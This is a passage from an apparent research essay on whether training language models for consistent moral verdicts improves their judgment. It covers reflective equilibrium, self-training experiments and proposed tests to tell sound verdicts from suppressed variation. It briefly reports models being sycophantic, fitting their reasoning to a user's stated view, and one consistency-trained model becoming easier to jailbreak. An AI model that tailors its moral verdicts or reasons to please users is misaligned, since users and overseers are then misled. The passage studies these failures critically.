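The illustrative figures are based on the assumption that, before training, better verdicts more often stay the same when the question is reworded. Oesterheld tested a similar assumption for a different task, judging critiques of arguments. He used the LMCA dataset, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) describe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. The version in their paper has 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Human experts rated each critique for how central its target is to the text, how strongly it attacks that target, and several other qualities, and gave it an overall score.

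One text contains a supposed derivation of an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9. Another critique is that calling all her beliefs true already implies that people ought to do what she thinks they ought to do. It scored between 0.95 and 1.

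Oesterheld measured competence by how well a model ranks critiques of the same text. A model loses nothing for ranking a pair as the experts did, and otherwise loses an amount proportional to the difference between the experts' scores for the two critiques. Competence here means agreement with a few experts, mostly Emery Cooper, who rated all but five of the 951 critiques. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well for superficial reasons, because critiques written by models are disproportionately weak and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong.

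To measure consistency, Oesterheld approved 398 slightly reworded critiques and compared each model's average scores for the original and reworded versions, using the corrected estimate described earlier. He sampled 20 to 40 responses for each wording. In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent judges were also better at ranking critiques.

| What varied | Number | Correlation | p-value |
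|---|---|---|---|
| Model, without one outlier | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| Model, with the outlier | – | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Prompt and temperature, GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The outlier is a Qwen model about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. It matters much less to the rank correlation, which is 0.35 with it and 0.36 without it. A more serious weakness of the comparison between models is that LMCA scores closely follow general ability, and stronger models may be more consistent for reasons unrelated to judging arguments. There are also clear exceptions, such as the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, which was among the most consistent.

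*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on ordinary benchmarks, models gave the same answer across all paraphrases for roughly 70 to 85 percent of questions on average. Yet several of the most consistent models had low accuracy.

The experiments on GPT-5 Nano and Haiku avoid comparing strong models with weak ones, because they changed only the instructions, examples and temperature. For GPT-5 Nano, consistency accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in competence (the correlation of 0.24, squared). The measurements were noisy, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The two models may also differ less than their results suggest, because with about a hundred settings each, the gap between 0.24 and Haiku's 0.03 could easily arise by chance. Oesterheld couldn't collect more data on Haiku because Anthropic had retired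 it.

A weak correlation can still help when choosing among many options. If consistency and competence both follow a bell curve, the most consistent of GPT-5 Nano's 116 settings should be about 0.6 standard deviations more competent than the average setting. With Haiku's correlation, the expected gain would be less than 0.1 standard deviations.

### The case for consistency as a reward

Oesterheld describes picking the best prompt in this way as an extremely crude form of training. He argues for going further because good rewards for philosophy are scarce, since nobody can check the final answers. Like Pres and colleagues, he expects people to agree more readily about consistency than about answers. He adds that models can generate the questions and check the replies automatically, which would make the reward easy to produce in large quantities. He hopes that a model would learn to think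 more carefully about problems in order to stay consistent. He presents this as an open question, and his correlations give it some support.

But choosing the most consistent prompt differs from training a model to be consistent. The prompts were random and hadn't been adjusted to produce agreement, so whatever made some of them more consistent could also have made the model judge better. Training changes the weights in whatever way raises the reward, including ways unrelated to judgment. The correlation in models not trained for consistency corresponds to the "before" column of the illustrative table and can't show how far training would move the model toward the "after" column.

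Consistency across different but related questions would be harder to achieve than consistency across paraphrases. Oesterheld's example comes from decision theory, where a model should be at least as confident in a conclusion as in a theory that implies it. In the doctor's case, a model's confidence that she must warn the partner shouldn't exceed its confidence that she may. If five moral claims form a chain in which each implies the next, only 6 of the 32 ways of accepting or rejecting them are consistent. The chain is a stricter test than paraphrases of one claim, which a model can answer consistently whether it accepts or rejects the claim. But a model can still pass the stricter test by accepting all five claims or rejecting all five. Coherentists face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent.

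Some of Oesterheld's later work uses consistency mainly to detect failure. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences obey logical constraints, such as never giving "A and B" a higher probability than A. A model generated nearly 14,000 constraints, but the researchers count only the 567 they checked themselves. They treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a reason not to trust the model's reasoning there by default. This test makes up 20 percent of the index, compared with 60 percent for agreement with expert ratings of arguments. The best models still fall well short of full consistency, so the test can still detect failures, though it would detect fewer if developers began training on such constraints.

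Rewording can also help test what a model learned from training that had a goal other than consistency. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model fine-tuned on the experts' ratings of critiques. Its ratings moved closer to the experts', mostly because it became better at recognising poor critiques. Many of these were written by models, so it could have improved by learning to recognise models' prose style. When the researchers reworded the critiques, the trained model still did better than the original model, which is evidence that it had learned more than style.

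## Consistency reached through reasons and consistency reached through a penalty

Suppose Tom says that a doctor should warn her patient's partner, and an hour later says that she shouldn't break the patient's confidence. A friend points out that warning the partner and breaking the confidence are the same act. Tom could become consistent by sticking to his first answer, or he could work out which answer is right. His answer would be equally steady either way, but he would gain a reason for it only if he worked it out.

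### Reflective equilibrium

Many moral philosophers would have Tom use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in 1971 and Norman Daniels later developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles. Tom starts with his considered judgments, the ones he makes when he knows enough about the case, isn't frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. He then looks for principles that fit and explain these judgments. When a judgment and a principle conflict, he may revise either.

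Tom might propose that a doctor may reveal a secret only if silence would expose someone to serious harm. This principle supports warning the partner, so he now has a reason to give up his second answer. Then he applies it to a patient who confides that he is about to leave his wife. The wife will be badly hurt, but Tom is sure the doctor should say nothing. This time he keeps his judgment and narrows the principle to serious danger to someone's health.

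In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person only smooths out irregularities in the judgments she already has. Rawls and Daniels preferred a wide version, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology and economics. Even her firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points". Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, so people can only approach this ideal.

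Daniels added that the background theories need some support of their own. Suppose Tom argues that doctors should keep patients' secrets because people avoid medical tests when doctors don't. This claim about testing strengthens his case if he learned it from clinic records, but not if he believes it only because he already thinks doctors should keep secrets.

### What people do when they judge the cases again

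*Fallible but improvable*, in which people repaired many of their inconsistencies on a second try, also compared three ways of judging the cases again. After two exploratory studies with 148 and 451 participants, each participant in the main experiment judged five pairs of cases. The second time, one group saw the cases on separate screens, and another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. The third group also saw each pair on one screen, but first reviewed their own earlier ratings and said whether they were consistent.

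The inconsistency score is the sum of the differences within the five pairs and ranges from 0 to 25. The "average reduction" column is the mean of the participants' individual percentage changes, so it differs from the change in the mean score.

| Second round | Mean score before | Mean score after | Average reduction | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
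| Same screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Same screen, after the consistency question | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

The advantage of seeing the cases together was modest (d = 0.27). The further gain from the consistency question could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Across all three groups, 30 percent of the inconsistencies stayed the same and 7 percent grew.

*Fallible but improvable* reports that participants who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it. However, some became more consistent without recognising any conflict, and others recognised one and left it alone. People can therefore make their judgments more consistent without the deliberate reasoning that Rawls described. The score measures only the distance between two ratings, so a participant who moved a sound judgment toward an unsound one counts as having improved. Although the experiment is good evidence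 that people can repair inconsistencies, it is much weaker evidence that their repaired judgments are right.

### Coherent results from bad starting points

Deliberate reasoning can also lead to views that are consistent but wrong. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think a person's initial confidence in a moral belief matches the confidence it deserves. If it doesn't, reflective equilibrium may turn prejudices into a consistent theory. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) gave the example of someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random. This person could be calm and well informed and have nothing to gain, so the view would pass Rawls's test for a considered judgment.

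Excluding unreasonable judgments at the start, an obvious remedy, already requires moral judgment to decide which ones are unreasonable. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we cannot derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to some kind of human judgment.

A filter can also remove judgments that should be kept. Rawls proposed discarding judgments that a person holds with little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who is only weakly drawn to equality and liberty. Rawls's filter would discard the judgments most likely to correct him. Training a model toward its majority answer carries the same risk when its minority answers are better.

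The strongest reply to Brandt defends the process of revision. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that critics focus on the starting conditions and overlook the holistic and social aspects of the method. They think the method works better if people test distorted commitments during the process than if they remove them beforehand. A believer in random killing presumably also thinks it would be wrong for a stranger to kill his daughter. He would have to explain why, hear other people's objections, and give up many of his other commitments to keep his original judgment.

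Such a judgment could still survive. T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, accepts that someone can follow the method conscientiously and still not be justified in holding the principles they reach. But views that have survived many objections are usually more credible than views that have faced none, and this is enough to make the method worth using.

Critics also point out that framing can distort the judgments people start with. Defenders answer that psychology is one of the background theories, so Tom can learn that the word "break" sways people and correct for it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments suggest that this is harder than it sounds, since framing still swayed philosophers despite their expertise and time to reflect.

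### How a penalty changes a verdict

In consistency training, a verdict meets only one objection, which is that another wording received a different answer. With the squared-gap loss (p − q)², each training step changes a weight w in proportion to

−2(p − q)(∂p/∂w − ∂q/∂w)

The first bracket is the gap between the answers, and the second measures how differently the weight affects them. If the model gives the same bad verdict under both wordings, the gap is zero and the penalty changes nothing. Tom could still revise such a verdict, because it might conflict with a principle or with his judgment about another case. He could also decide that the two cases weren't equivalent, as some people would about the flood gate. Training can't remove a pair from the developer's list in this way, because it changes only the model's weights.

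The formula contains no reason for the change, but it favours changing weights that treat the two wordings differently. In a simplified example, the model's log-odds of answering yes are k(F + c) for the "warn" wording and k(F − c) for the "confidence" wording, where F stands for the facts of the case and c for the overtones of the words. The factor k starts at 1 and controls how strongly the model responds to anything in a prompt. The doctor model's answers of 0.80 and 0.40 correspond to F = 0.49 and c = 0.90.

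Someone who recognised that the choice of words was irrelevant would set c to zero and change nothing else, which would give 0.62 under both wordings. The first small training step also lowers c, but for every 0.10 it takes off c, it takes about 0.08 off k and adds 0.02 to F. Lowering k makes the model less responsive to every fact in every case, including consent and danger. F rises only because the lower of the two probabilities moves more easily, which has nothing to do with the doctor's duties. Adding a loss term for accuracy on agreed cases would counteract the fall in k.

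A reason also helps settle which other cases a change should affect. Tom's principle covers a bus driver who hides his epilepsy, because the passengers are in danger, but not a patient who hides a love affair. Changing a model's weights also affects its answers to other prompts, since it uses the same weights for them, but no principle limits which answers change. This may be why, in Gautam and colleagues' experiments, training a model to stay calm under repeated rejection made it easier to jailbreak.

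The philosopher Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, distinguishes producing consistent outputs from relying on consistency to produce them. Tom relied on consistency when he used the conflict between his answers to work out what the doctor should do. A model trained with a penalty for disagreement only has to produce consistent outputs.

### Verdicts instilled without argument

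A defender of consistency training could reply that people also acquire many moral verdicts without argument. Parents teach a child not to read other people's letters long before she can follow a justification. As an adult, she may still be able to say only that it is wrong, but few people would call her verdict worthless for that reason. Reflective equilibrium starts from whatever considered judgments a person has, however she acquired them. Queloz suggests that our values accumulated from many different traditions. If acquiring a verdict without argument were enough to discredit it, we would have to reject nearly all human moral verdicts.

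This reply shows that training doesn't discredit a verdict merely by causing it, but some causes do count against a verdict. Peter Singer argues that people object more to pushing a man off a footbridge than to diverting a trolley because killing at close quarters was possible throughout human evolution, whereas trolleys are recent. It doesn't matter morally how long a way of killing has been possible, so he thinks we shouldn't rely on the difference between these intuitions. The same argument applies to a model that advises silence only because its developer chose the "confidence" wording as the anchor.

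Ordinary upbringing also differs from a consistency penalty. A closer parallel would be parents who scolded their daughter whenever she gave two different answers to the same question, but never told her which answer was right or why. She might grow up with sensible views, but the scolding would have discouraged her from noticing the conflicts that lead people to think again. As an adult, she could still reconsider when her views didn't fit a new case. A model can do something similar within a conversation, but its weights normally stay the same, so its answers to other users don't change.

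### Training a model on its own inferences

A developer can make gradient updates more like reasoning by choosing the training data. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, had language models draw conclusions from their own beliefs and then trained them on the resulting text. The experiments used an invented language with 200 names and two relations, readable as "taller than" and "shorter than". Simulated writers, each with a consistent ranking of some of the named individuals, produced the initial training texts.

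The models picked up inconsistent beliefs from these consistent writers. Suppose one writer ranks three people, from tallest to shortest, as Ann, Ben, Cy; a second ranks them Ben, Cy, Ann; and a third ranks them Cy, Ann, Ben. Two of the three writers believe that Ann is taller than Ben, two that Ben is taller than Cy, and two that Cy is taller than Ann. No ranking fits all three majority views. Betz and Richardson found that a model's confidence in a sentence roughly matched the share of writers who accepted it, at least when most writers had a view. The models therefore tended to learn such cycles, and some of the 120 models violated as many as one in five of the logical constraints the researchers checked. A model could plausibly become inconsistent about ethics in the same way, by learning the majority view on each question from writers who follow different moral theories.

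In each of 600 training steps, Betz and Richardson prompted a model with sentences it strongly believed and let it continue. In the texts it wrote, sentences followed from earlier ones far more often than they contradicted them. The researchers kept the texts that the model scored as most probable, hid the relation words, and trained the model to fill them in. Sometimes a text contained a sentence that the model scored as improbable, and training on such a text shifted the model's beliefs.

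One group of models had learned from 15 writers who disagreed widely and expressed only some of their beliefs. Self-training cut these models' share of violations from about 15 percent to less than 4 percent. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. The models' beliefs usually became less definite at first and then steadily more definite, so the models didn't reduce violations by becoming noncommittal. Consistency was not an explicit goal of the training, so the improvement seems to have come from the inferences.

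In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) then gave similar models new evidence. If a model believes that Ben is taller than Cy and learns that Ann is taller than Ben, it should become more confident that Ann is taller than Cy. With self-training, the models adjusted related beliefs roughly in line with probability theory. Experiments without self-training showed that it was essential for keeping the models' beliefs coherent as evidence came in. A principle makes this kind of spread possible for Tom.

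But the method covers only part of reflective equilibrium. The invented language can't express its own rules, so the models had no principles to revise. There was no true ranking to compare their beliefs with. Reversing every comparison in a consistent ranking produces another consistent ranking, so Brandt's objection applies here too. Betz and Richardson leave open whether the method would work in a natural language, and they didn't test moral judgments.

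A developer could try something similar with moral verdicts by putting both wordings in one prompt, much as *Fallible but improvable* put both cases on one screen. The model could argue for a single answer and then be trained on that argument. However, Africa and Mani found that several methods of training on self-written text made sycophancy more common, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded better arguments without getting better verdicts.

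### Whether values fit together

Reflective equilibrium and consistency training both usually treat a conflict between moral judgments as something to repair. Queloz questions this for conflicts between values. Truths about geography form a system. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and a map that shows otherwise is wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that truths form a connected web into which lies don't fit. If so, a model could in principle fill gaps and correct mistakes in its training data. Queloz argues that a model may not be able to do this in ethics, because truths about values may not form such a system.

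He relies on value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values, that some of them can't be fully realised together, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict. The doctor ought to keep silent because the patient has a claim to secrecy, but she also ought to speak because the partner is in danger. The conflict gives her no reason to doubt either claim. She has to judge which matters more in this case, and the value she overrules still matters, so she feels regret or owes the patient an apology. If values conflict in this way, a developer who filters a model's values for consistency will distort how the model represents them.

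Utilitarians and many Kantians would reject the premise. Utilitarians see both considerations as aspects of one value, and these Kantians hold that two duties that can't be fulfilled together can't both be real. One can also accept pluralism and still doubt that it makes moral truths inconsistent. "Secrecy counts in favour of silence" and "danger counts in favour of speaking" are logically compatible, so a consistent model can accept both. On this view, Queloz's argument has more force against coherence than against consistency, because a model that knows how one conflict between values was resolved may still be unable to infer how the next one should be.

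Pluralism doesn't justify the doctor model's framing effect. "Warn the partner" and "break the patient's confidence" raise the same conflict of values. If the danger to the partner matters more than confidentiality in this case, it does so under both wordings. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in some hard choices neither option is better and the two aren't exactly equal, so the person choosing has to consider what matters more to her. Two doctors could then reasonably decide differently, but neither would have a reason to change her mind because the question used a different verb. Penalizing a model for giving two verdicts on the same question is therefore compatible with real conflicts of value.

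Broader objectives are riskier because they can build in disputed moral claims. A developer might penalise a model for saying yes to both "Ought she to speak?" and "Ought she to keep silent?" This seems reasonable if "ought" means what she should do overall, but it rules out a pluralist's description of a dilemma in which she really has both obligations. Rewarding a model for applying one fixed ranking of justice and mercy to every case would also build in a claim that pluralists deny.

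Even the narrow demand can hide a conflict if the penalty applies to whole answers. One answer might emphasize the danger to the partner and the other the betrayal of the patient, and penalizing the difference could remove one of these considerations from both. A developer can avoid this by comparing only the verdicts. Queloz also discusses Kaleido, a model that lists the values bearing on a situation and estimates whether each one supports or opposes the act. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it might list honesty and the friend's well-being. If the doctor model gave such a list with its verdict, it could advise warning the partner under both wordings and still tell the user what the patient would lose.

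## Tests that could tell better-founded verdicts from suppressed variation

If a trained model gives the same answer to "warn the partner" and "break the patient's confidence", those two prompts can't show whether its answer depends on the facts of the case or the model has only learned to give matching answers.

Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, they separate moral performance, producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model can perform well without competence because its training data includes experts' moral test questions and commentary on the answers. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)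 describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

Haas and colleagues recommend writing new cases and varying them in many ways, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should change when the party is added but not when the day is changed. Consistency training rewards a model only for keeping its verdict the same, so a developer who has used it needs other tests to find out whether the verdict still changes when a morally relevant detail does.

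In the table, "partly run" means that researchers have tried some form of the test on moral verdicts but have not used it to compare a model before and after consistency training.

| Test | If verdicts are better founded | If variation is only suppressed | What could mislead | Status for moral verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New kinds of rewording | Wording matters less here too | Wording matters less only for the kinds used in training | A model that ignores everything also passes | Partly run |
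| 2. Contrast pairs | The verdict still responds to relevant facts | It may respond less than before training | The model may react to a word instead of the fact | Partly run |
| 3. Reversed anchor | The copy with the sound verdict does better on some measure | Both copies do equally well | One copy may be harder to train | Proposal |
| 4. Removing the stated reason | The verdict weakens | The verdict stays and the model cites another reason | A second good reason may support the verdict | Proposal |
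| 5. Good and bad counterarguments | Only the good ones change the verdict | Both kinds change it, or neither does | Testers must judge which arguments are good | Partly run |
| 6. Probing and patching | Wording no longer affects the states that produce the verdict | It still does, and a later step cancels the effect | Information that a probe can read may play no part in the verdict | Partly run |

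### Rewordings of a kind absent from training

A developer can sort rewordings into families, such as synonyms, option order, point of view and answer format, then train on some families and test on the rest. If the model learned to rely on the facts of the case, wording should also matter less in the held-out families. Improvement should be limited to the families used in training if the model learned to disregard particular phrases. Answer format would be a demanding test, since Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when asked for a brief open reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

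The test needs a control for the effects of extra training. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, a model fine-tuned without any biased prompts also showed part of the improvement on unfamiliar biases, and a tester should subtract that part.

Tennant and colleagues measured several effects on moral verdicts that could serve as unfamiliar families, such as the effect of giving the user's two reasons in one message or two. They tested commercial models without training them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared a model before and after training that never rewarded matching verdicts. The model's verdicts became steadier, but this may only reflect greater certainty.

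A tester who measures only the gap between probabilities can mistake greater certainty for greater consistency. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering yes are 2 under one wording and 1 under another, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. If training tripled both log-odds, the probabilities would rise to 0.998 and 0.953. The gap in probability would fall from 15 points to less than 5, even though the gap in log-odds would grow from 1 to 3. A tester should therefore report the gap in both probability and log-odds.

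Even a large improvement on unfamiliar rewordings is compatible with over-invariance, which only changes of fact can reveal.

### Contrast pairs

Suppose a model changes its verdict on 15 percent of rewordings and on 72 percent of contrast pairs, in which a morally relevant fact has changed. A developer trains it in two ways, producing models A and B. Model A changes its verdict on 4 percent of rewordings and 70 percent of contrast pairs, and model B on 3 percent and 12 percent. Both methods removed most of the framing effect, but the first left the response to facts almost intact, while the second removed most of it. Model B would still score slightly better on a test of consistency alone.

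Even a perfect model would keep the same verdict on some contrast pairs. If the doctor learns that her patient has already infected a previous partner, the case for a warning gets stronger, so a model that already advised a warning should still advise it. Testers should write down in advance which way each new fact counts, then measure whether the model's probability of answering yes moves that way. This also identifies a model that changes its verdicts often but at random.

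A model might respond to the edited word rather than to the fact that the edit changes. If "without" makes it disapprove of whatever follows, it will judge "without his agreement" correctly and "without an umbrella" badly. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) includes 23 "twins" that help with this problem. One twin contrasts driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. The wording is nearly the same, but in the first case someone else bears the risk. The paper tested 14 models, each with and without the word "morally" in the prompt. In 11 of these 28 combinations, the judgment was reliably stronger when others bore the harm, and it was reliably weaker in none. In the other 17, the models may have been reacting to little more than the shared words, or 23 examples may have been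 too few to show a difference.

A different difficulty is that the new facts Tennant and colleagues introduced often mix the moral with the practical, as they acknowledge. A separate model wrote each fact as a strong reason against whatever the tested model had just recommended. In one example, a hotel guest who has been advised to expose the management's practices replies that she has no internet connection and is leaving in two hours. That changes what she can do more than what she ought to do, so a model could respond sensibly without weighing any moral consideration. Pairs of cases that differ only in consent, danger or a promise would be a cleaner test.

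Some evidence suggests that models have trouble picking out relevant details. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that several models did worse than people at identifying morally relevant features buried among irrelevant ones. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can replace participants in psychological research. They found that when slight changes in wording greatly changed the meaning, the models' responses differed notably from people's. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model other researchers had built to simulate human psychology.

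### A reversed-anchor control

A developer who anchors the doctor model on the "warn" wording can train a second copy toward the opposite verdict, using the same questions and number of training steps. One copy might then answer yes 95 percent of the time under every wording, and the other 5 percent of the time. Both have a gap of zero between wordings and a flip rate of 9.5 percent. If the doctor ought to do one thing or the other, at least one copy almost always gives the wrong advice, so neither the gap nor the flip rate can show whether a verdict is right.

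The reasoning applies to any measure. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

odds that the verdict is sound, given the score = prior odds × P(score | sound) / P(score | unsound)

If sound and unsound copies get the same score, the fraction is 1 and the score does not change the odds. This control therefore tests the measures more than the model. The control is a proposal, but its logic resembles Farquhar and colleagues' proof that any yes-or-no property can satisfy the CCS loss.

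When the copies score differently, the higher-scoring copy's verdict isn't necessarily right. The original model may have already leaned toward that verdict, so that training toward the other required larger changes and did more damage to its general abilities. Such training can be uneven. In An and Du's experiment, the utilitarian copy came much closer to its target than the deontological one did.

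A developer can reduce this problem by choosing questions on which the original model was about evenly split. They can also test the measures on cases where people agree, for instance by training a copy of the model to approve of torturing an animal for fun. A measure that can't tell this copy from a normal one won't settle the doctor's case, but a measure that passes this easy test might still fail on hard questions.

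### Removing the reason the model gave

Suppose the doctor model answers yes with probability 0.80 and gives the danger to the partner as the deciding reason. A tester can start a new conversation in which the partner is immune to the infection. If the danger was the real reason for the answer, the probability should fall sharply. It should hardly change if the tester instead alters a detail the model described as unimportant, such as how long the couple have lived together. If training has fixed the verdict and the model produces reasons to fit it, the probability will stay near 0.80 even when the partner is immune, and the model will give another reason, perhaps that partners should be honest with each other.

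A verdict can rightly stay the same after one reason is removed if the case contains another sufficient reason. For example, if the law also requires doctors to report the infection, the model may properly advise a warning even when the partner is immune, so the tester should also remove both reasons at once. Deleting a sentence about danger may not remove that reason, because readers will assume that an infection is dangerous unless the prompt says otherwise.

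The reason a model gives may also differ between runs. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5 and two open models reason about moral questions in four steps. Another model then divided 100 points among five moral theories for each step, according to how much the step drew on each. The leading theory changed in 55 to 58 percent of moves from one step to the next, and one theory led throughout in only 16 to 18 percent of answers. Some of these changes are small shifts of emphasis, since the leading theory often had only about 35 points. Still, a tester may learn little from removing one cited reason from one run, and should repeat the check over many runs.

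More troubling, Tennant and colleagues found that when a user had stated a view, the tested models used more language that justified it, especially in their next reply. They call this pattern moral deliberative sycophancy, meaning that the model adapts its reasoning as well as its verdict to the user. Another model identified the justifying language, so the finding depends on that model's judgment. Changing the facts would test more directly whether the stated reasons matter.

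The check is a proposal, but it fits a broader idea that Pres and colleagues call meta-level consistency, in which a model's description of its behaviour should match what it does. They want developers to train models for this, either by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour. Correcting the description could make the check useless for judging verdicts. A model could learn to predict accurately that it would advise a warning even if the partner were immune, and its verdict would be no better founded.

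### Good and bad counterarguments

A tester can object to the model's verdict, sometimes with a good reason, such as that the partner already knows about the infection, and sometimes with a bad one, such as "everyone I know would stay quiet". The good and bad objections should match in length, tone and confidence, so that the model can't tell them apart by style. A model with well-founded verdicts should respond mainly to the good objections. A model that has learned to keep its answer whatever happens will ignore both kinds, and a sycophantic model will give in to both.

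Huang and colleagues tried three kinds of persuasion on 40 answers from the two open models. An appeal to authority changed the model's reported judgment in 95 to 100 percent of cases, and emotional manipulation did so in 70 to 85 percent. An argument that reframed the case in terms of its consequences changed the judgment in 40 percent of cases where one moral theory had led throughout, and in 80 percent where the leading theory had changed. Across all three kinds of persuasion, the rates for these two groups were 68 and 88 percent.

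Huang and colleagues conclude that inconsistent reasoning makes a model easier to persuade. The effect is statistically significant by their test (p = 0.015), but the test treats the 120 persuasion attempts as independent, although each answer supplied three of them. A judgment that was only modified could also count as "changed", so some of these models may only have conceded a point. The experiment did not include a set of good objections for comparison, and an argument about consequences can be a good reason to reconsider. A low rate of change could therefore mean either sound judgment or stubbornness.

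Tennant and colleagues came closer to the full test by comparing the effect of relevant new facts with that of remarks about the weather and the user's bare opinion. But remarks about the weather are easy to recognize as irrelevant, so ignoring them proves little. A harder version would use bad objections that stay on the subject.

One way to write objections systematically is to use *argumentation theory*, which catalogues common patterns of argument and critical questions for each. If a model argues that silence would harm the partner, a critic might ask how likely the harm is, or whether the patient could tell her himself. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses such questions to challenge each step of a model's moral argument, on the expectation that a model that only imitates moral reasoning will fail under such specific challenges. Testers would still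 have to judge which replies are good, so they should begin with objections whose merits people agree on.

### Probing and patching

A tester with access to a model's activations can look for the effect of the wording before it reaches the answer. The simplest tool is a probe, which might detect from the activations whether the prompt said "warn" or "break". It will probably succeed in any model, because a model has to represent the words to reply sensibly. The tester therefore needs to find out whether the difference still affects the parts of the computation that produce the verdict.

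Patching can test this by copying activations from one run into another, as Irpan and colleagues did to reduce sycophancy. After successful consistency training, copying everything from the "break" run into the "warn" run would not change the verdict, because both runs already end in the same one, so the tester has to copy one component at a time.

In the simplified doctor model, the facts contribute 0.49 to the log-odds of yes and the overtones add or subtract 0.90. After training, both wordings could give 0.49, a probability of 0.62, either because training removed the overtones or because it added a later correction that cancels them. In the second case, copying only the overtone component from the "break" run into the "warn" run gives 0.49 − 0.90 − 0.90 = −1.31, and the probability drops to 0.21, which reveals the hidden framing effect. This test works only if the correction responds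 to the word itself. If it responds to the copied component, it will adjust, and the probability will stay at 0.62.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes a hypothesis about untrained framing effects that such experiments could test: a prompt's surface vocabulary selects which family of internal features dominates, and the model then generates its answer within that frame. The evidence comes from observing one small model on 54 moral prompts. The paper notes that this evidence can't rule out alternatives, such as reasoning that properly adapts to the subject, and that the most active features may not be the ones that cause the answer.

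### Moral content or the word "morally"

To check whether training preserved a model's moral reasoning, testers first have to find the components involved, and they can easily pick the wrong ones. Liga and colleagues asked whether the components that change moral answers respond to moral content, to judgments of any kind, or only to the word "morally".

The researchers used pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs concerned prudence, etiquette, aesthetics, the quality of evidence, or things that involve no conduct at all. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers then had 14 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, complete each phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". They compared the probabilities of words such as "acceptable" and words such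 as "wrong".

In each model, the researchers had already located the ten attention heads whose effect on moral answers most exceeded their effect on neutral ones. Attention heads are small units that bring in information from earlier words. On the new pairs, these heads contributed about equally to moral judgments and to judgments by other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Disabling the heads removed about a fifth of the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair, and slightly more for the other norms. On 400 one-sentence moral scenarios from an existing benchmark, it removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads. The models seem to use much the same components to judge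 a moral violation, such as theft, as to judge a breach of another norm, such as a rude remark.

Liga and colleagues also examined features, the patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations. The features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". A phrase about the harvest, followed by "is morally", activated them 70 to 99 percent as strongly as a moral phrase did. Without "morally", their response to moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its earlier level. A developer who monitored these features during consistency training would largely be detecting whether that word was present.

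Poor controls can also make attention heads look specific to moral judgment. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads at first appeared to affect moral answers more than neutral ones, but the neutral prompts had different endings and answer words. When Liga and colleagues instead compared moral pairs with judgments by other norms that had the same ending and answer words, the average effect on moral pairs fell from 2.25 to 1.03 times the effect on the controls. They also used a check much like the reversed anchor. Heads chosen for their effect on half of the moral pairs affected the other half 1.04 times as much as the non-moral pairs, and heads chosen for their effect on non-moral pairs affected those 1.01 times as much as the moral pairs. Neither difference is evidence of a special moral component.

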